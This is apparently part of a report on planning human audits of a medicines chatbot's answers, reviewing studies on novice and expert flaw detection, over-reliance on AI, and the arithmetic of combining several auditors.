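*Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing novice and expert audits of the same system. Fourteen teenagers aged 14 and 15 audited the image model in Effect House, TikTok's tool for making filters that redraw people's photos. One of them had noticed that the prompt "tennis player" turned a Black woman white, while "basketball player" turned her into a Black man. The group then tried four prompts for each of 25 occupations on 12 portraits, a total of 1,200 tests.

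The researchers, who had professional auditing experience, later analysed the same images. The teenagers' figures here come from small groups, each of which chose its own way of counting.

| Share of redrawn images | Teenagers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Rappers who looked masculine | 96% | 96% |
| Carpenters who looked like men | 92% | 94% |
| Fast-food workers who looked feminine | 80% | 75% |
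| Nail technicians who looked feminine | 87% | 75% |
| Priests who looked like men | 100% | 83% |

The figures differ by up to 17 points, but they all skew in the same direction. The researchers' labels aren't a perfect standard. When they tried to code changes in skin tone and exaggerated gender, they agreed on only about half of the images and had to replace both categories. They also gave the teenagers considerable help by wording the final hypothesis, supplying the portraits and setting up the spreadsheet. The comparison is therefore better evidence that teenagers can analyse results than that they can run an audit alone.

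Their most useful contribution was reporting changes in age, which five of the six groups did even though the hypothesis covered only race and gender. The researchers checked and found that signs of age had changed in 47% of the images and apparent race in 13%. Morales-Navarro and colleagues say that professional audits rarely look at age.

In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (Solyst, Peng and colleagues, 2025), 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 tried to "break" an image generator, an image search and a search bar's suggestions during a two-hour workshop. They drew on their hobbies, their social identities and their knowledge of fast-moving trends. The study had no expert audit for comparison, so it can't show whether professionals would have missed the problems the teenagers found.

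### Harms people know and errors they can't see

The teenagers could judge the images by looking at them. Customers can also detect some flaws in advice about medicines directly, because they know whether they understood it, whether they found it condescending, and whether they could follow it on a Sunday night without a car.

Customers have no such advantage in spotting a wrong maximum dose, because it reads like a right one. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, lay people caught only about 55% of the flawed answers to medication questions. Customers may not recognise a harm even after it happens. For example, someone who bleeds after taking ibuprofen with warfarin may never connect the bleeding with a warning that the chatbot left out.

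Some customers have narrow expert knowledge. A patient who has taken methotrexate every Monday for ten years might catch a mistaken "once a day" faster than a pharmacist who seldom dispenses it, but that knowledge won't help the patient check an answer about eye drops. The pharmacists should therefore ask customers what counts as a bad answer and which questions to test, but someone with training should decide whether a dose is safe.

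### The arithmetic of several auditors

In Dong and colleagues' study, teachers checking an AI judge's scores caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of sound scores. If three auditors with those rates each read every answer, their mistakes were independent, and one flag was enough to count an answer as flawed, together they would detect about 82% of flaws (1 − 0.56³) and wrongly flag about 27% of sound answers (1 − 0.9³).

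Majority voting works differently. If *r* is the chance that one auditor flags an answer, the chance that at least two of three flag it is

3*r*²(1 − *r*) + *r*³.

This gives a detection rate of 41% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. Voting removes most false alarms but detects slightly fewer flaws than a single auditor. With three auditors, a vote raises the detection rate only if each catches more than half the flaws.

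For 200 answers, 40 of them flawed, the expected results are as follows.

| Rule | Flaws caught, of 40 | Sound answers flagged, of 160 | Reported flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 18 | 16 | 17% |
| Any of three flags | 33 | 43 | 38% |
| At least two of three flag | 16 | 4 | 10% |

The true rate is 20%, so the pharmacists shouldn't publish any of these figures without correcting them. Counting an answer as flawed if any auditor flags it is a reasonable way to screen answers if someone then removes the false alarms. A majority vote makes more sense when each auditor is already good and false alarms cause serious problems.

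#### Shared blind spots

The 82% figure assumes that the auditors miss flaws independently, which is unlikely. Suppose half of the flaws are obvious and half are subtle, and each auditor catches 80% of the obvious ones and 8% of the subtle ones. Each auditor still catches 44% overall. Three auditors together catch 99% of the obvious flaws but only 22% of the subtle ones, for a total of 61%. If all three always missed the same flaws, the second and third auditors would add nothing.

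Majority voting sharpens the contrast. In the same example, it catches 90% of the obvious flaws and 2% of the subtle ones, so when one auditor notices a subtle flaw, the others nearly always outvote them.

Adding reviewers with different knowledge should help an audit more than adding similar reviewers. The model developer and the scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study shared only 20 of their 49 error labels, which suggests that, for example, a pharmacist and someone who knows how chatbots fail may overlook different flaws.

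#### Screening before an expert

Passing only flagged answers to an expert saves time but catches fewer flaws than having the expert read everything. The experts in Agarwal and colleagues' study caught about 78% of flaws in short health answers. An expert with that rate who read only what the three screeners flagged would catch 78% of the 82% of flaws they caught, or about 64% of the total.

This calculation assumes that a flag only prompts the expert to read the answer. A screener who writes "the leaflet says once a week" also directs the expert to the flaw, which could raise the expert's detection rate a good deal. In the DeepFact study, specialists' accuracy on hidden test claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9% after AI agents disputed their verdicts and supplied evidence.

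### When the model is usually right

The pharmacists would like shop assistants to do the screening, but the chatbot probably knows more about most medicines than the assistants do. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on people in this position. Participants judged answers to hard two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The model's answers were right 75% of the time, so a participant who accepted them all would have scored 75%.

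In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. They first guessed alone, getting 55% right, and then questioned GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes per question. Half of them also read two arguments written by the model, one for each possible answer. Those who read the arguments got 73% right in the end, compared with 69% for the others. The arguments showed no significant benefit in the planned tests, and neither group did better than the model.

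The arguments did help on questions where the model's answer was wrong, although the team hadn't planned that comparison. People who read both sides moved less towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, which helps only when it is wrong. With three right answers for every wrong one, losing three percentage points of accuracy on the right ones cancels a gain of nine on the wrong ones. People who read both sides also gave somewhat less accurate probabilities.

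An auditor needs a detection rate instead, which can be roughly estimated from the published figures. Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants ended up with the right answer to it, a detection rate of 38%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they failed to accept about 18% of the model's right answers.

Recchia and colleagues read all 72 of those conversations. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer and the participant only had to accept it. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or did both. Most of the remaining 12 involved luck or slips.

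The second experiment is the main one in the conference version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026). It gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received six research questions per answer, which GPT-4 had written to help them check it. This group got 73% right, and the others got 74%.

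Research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Participants often said they had found nothing to contradict the model, and they took this as support. Experts also reviewed the research questions for the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, and judged only 39% of these questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

Nahar and colleagues found that search results made people more sceptical of wrong answers, which seems to conflict with the findings of Recchia and colleagues. But about nine in ten searches in the Nahar study found the right answer, whereas Recchia and colleagues reworded their questions to prevent that. Shop assistants can probably check a maximum dose that appears in a leaflet. If they have to research whether an unusual combination of drugs is safe, they may find a few reassuring pages and approve a dangerous answer.

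Both models date from 2023. Newer ones are right more often, which may make their remaining errors harder for people to find. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 study in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On factual questions, longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. Perhaps people did well by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest, a strategy that helps less as models answer more questions correctly. Harder questions might also explain both the longer conversations and the mistakes.

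### Critiques, first verdicts and training

A screener can reject a flawed answer for a bad reason, such as flagging the methotrexate answer because it sounds curt. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five sets of long answers, in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts either confirmed that an answer was correct or identified its specific errors, so researchers can test whether a form of help leads people to the real flaw. The pharmacists can apply the same standard to planted errors by counting a catch only if the screener names the error. The collection focuses on errors bad enough to produce a wrong conclusion, so it is less suited to testing whether people notice a missing warning in an otherwise correct answer.

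#### AI critiques

A model can write a critique, or list of possible faults, for each answer a screener reads. The *FindTheFlaws* paper describes a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people doing fairly simple tasks found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's critiques than when they worked unaided. In *ExCritique* (2026), people checking AI-written explanations found more of the problematic explanations with an interactive visual tool than with a simpler tool. Both results concern flaws found, but an auditor also needs to know how many sound answers people wrongly rejected.

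Other tests have been less encouraging. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports that AI-written analyses did not significantly change people's accuracy or how much they relied on an AI system's recommendations, whether they saw the analyses all at once or one at a time. A critique may help most when it points to something specific the reader can check, such as a sentence that contradicts the leaflet.

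#### Deciding before seeing the AI's verdict

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies for over-reliance into two groups. Some make people consider the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand the AI system and how reliable it is. Asking screeners to commit to a verdict before they see the AI's belongs to the first group.

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer doesn't seem to be enough to stop them deferring to it when it is wrong. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' experiments guessed first, and they still deferred to many wrong answers. The physicians who used CORA also answered alone first, then gave up 17 of 48 right answers when CORA was wrong. None of these experiments had a group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so deciding first may still have helped.

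A first verdict can also make people stubborn. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes people who seemed to form a strong opinion on first reading a long text and then overrode a correct AI suggestion. In other cases, an AI flag led people to re-examine deceptive behaviour they would have dismissed and judge it correctly. The surest benefit of deciding first is that it leaves a record. If a shop assistant records a verdict before and after seeing the AI's, the pharmacists can count how often the assistant switched from a right verdict to a wrong one.

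*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions designed to make people reason about an answer helped them recognise flawed claims, and other work in which making verification more worthwhile reduced over-reliance. Recchia and colleagues found that telling people about a £6 bonus had no significant effect. But people would earn the bonus only if the model they had questioned became more accurate by imitating how they questioned it, so it gave them only an indirect incentive to check an answer carefully.

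#### Training novices

There is little evidence on training people to audit chatbots. Solyst and colleagues gave their teenage participants a 15-minute lesson on AI fairness between two rounds of testing, and the teenagers' ideas about what to test became more developed. In *Youth as Peer Auditors* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024), 13 teenagers did auditing tasks in interviews before and after a two-week workshop. Afterwards, all 13 identified possible biases and suggested causes in the data or the model's design. Neither study compared the teenagers with an untrained group, so practice with the tasks could explain some of the improvement.

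A larger experiment tested what kind of guidance helps novices, though in a different job. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026), 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics replied to children's mistakes. Without guidance, their replies scored 0.84 points below experts' replies on a ten-point scale. Guidance based on interviews with experts cut the gap to 0.43. With guidance that a model had extracted from examples of experts' and novices' replies, the novices scored 0.09 points above the experts, which is no real difference.

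A language model gave the scores, and the clearest advantage of the example-based guidance was more caring replies, so the result is little evidence of whether such guidance helps people find wrong doses. Still, experts often can't explain everything they do, so the pharmacists could train shop assistants with real answers they have flagged and the leaflet passages that justified the flags. A short checklist also seems worth adding, because NASA scientists reported more invented citation details once they had a list of questions to work through.

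### Dividing an audit between people and AI

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tested a division of labour across a whole audit. They based it on earlier research and 15 meetings with industry practitioners.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Think of test questions | AI suggests, a person chooses |
| Read the replies and decide what to ask next | A person |
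| Identify failures | AI flags, a person confirms |
| Write the report | AI drafts, a person edits |
| Group findings from many reports | AI |
| Decide which findings matter | A person |

Seventy-one students, most of whom had never done this kind of testing, looked for failures in a shopping chatbot. They worked for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without it, some starting with help and others without. Their attempts to provoke a failure succeeded 16% of the time with help (51 of 310) and 4% of the time without it (11 of 248). Students also tried more kinds of attack when they had help, an average of 3.3 compared with 2.5.

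The students decided what counted as a success, and when they had AI help, they did so after seeing the AI's opinion. The increase could therefore reflect better attacks, more generous scoring or both. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

The AI flagged 275 of the 310 attempts as failures. The students chose the same failure type as the AI on 96% of those, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student admitted to spending little time thinking about the reports when working with AI.

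The students counted only 51 attempts as successes, so they may not have over-relied on the AI as heavily as this suggests. They kept or chose a failure type for at least 224 flagged attempts that they didn't count as successes. They seem to have often disagreed with the AI about whether an attempt succeeded but left its labels unchanged. Without independent verdicts, nobody can tell whether they were right. Either way, an audit that published the AI's labels as the students' own findings would be misleading.

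Park and colleagues distinguish help that gives people material to think about, such as suggested questions, from help that does the thinking for them, such as ready-made verdicts and reports. The distinction is sensible, but all the AI tools were available together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Six students also said that the suggestions narrowed their own ideas.

The team also interviewed four practitioners, who wanted to rerun successful attacks after a fix and to know whether the auditing tools were up to date.

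### An allocation for the medicines chatbot

Suppose the pharmacists have 200 logged answers to audit. About 30 concern pregnancy, breastfeeding, children or taking two medicines together. Another 10 concern drugs such as methotrexate, where one mistake can kill. These 40 or so go straight to a pharmacist.

Two trained shop assistants and a model judge screen the other 160 answers separately, and any answer that at least one of them flags goes to a pharmacist. If 16 of the 160 are flawed and each screener catches 44% of flawed answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, as above, the pharmacist will receive about 13 flawed answers and 39 sound ones. The other 108 pass, including about three flawed ones. If the screeners shared blind spots like those in the earlier example, about six flawed answers would pass.

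The pharmacist then reads the flagged answers mixed with a random third of the passed ones, or 36. Each flawed answer among these 36 counts three times, because it represents three passed answers. If the pharmacist finds six flawed answers in the first 40, 13 among the flagged ones and one among the 36, the estimate is 6 + 13 + 3 = 22 flawed answers, or 11%, before any correction for the pharmacist's own errors. The estimate is rough, since one more flawed answer among the 36 would raise it to 12.5%.

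If the pharmacist rejects a flag that came with a leaflet passage, a second pharmacist rules on it without knowing who took which side. A few customers decide disputes about whether an answer is clear or condescending.

| Choice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Customers suggest test cases and rule on clarity and tone | Evidence that users notice harms professionals miss, though not from medicines chatbots; letting them rule is a judgment |
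| The riskiest answers go straight to a pharmacist | Evidence from one study that people with health degrees catch more flaws; the list of topics is a judgment about harm |
| Any flag from three screeners counts | Arithmetic, which overstates the gain if they share blind spots |
| Assistants decide before seeing the model judge's verdict | Mostly judgment; it leaves a record of their unaided verdicts |
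| Assistants check leaflets and train on pharmacists' past flags | Evidence that search results help with general questions; the case for examples comes from mathematics tutoring |
| A second pharmacist rules on disputed flags from the evidence | Evidence that specialists improve when someone disputes their verdicts with evidence; hiding names is a judgment |
| A pharmacist reads a random third of passed answers | Sampling theory; the fraction depends on the budget |

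Under this plan, the pharmacist still reads 128 of the 200 answers (40 + 52 + 36), and the assistants make 320 judgments to spare the pharmacist only 72. In an audit this small, the pharmacist might as well read all 200. With 2,000 answers and a sample of 100 passed ones, the pharmacist would read about half, which might justify training the assistants.

The pharmacists can test the plan by sending 40 planted errors through the whole process and giving the same 40 to a pharmacist who reads every answer. If the process catches 24 and the pharmacist alone catches 30, they can decide whether the time saved justifies missing six more errors.
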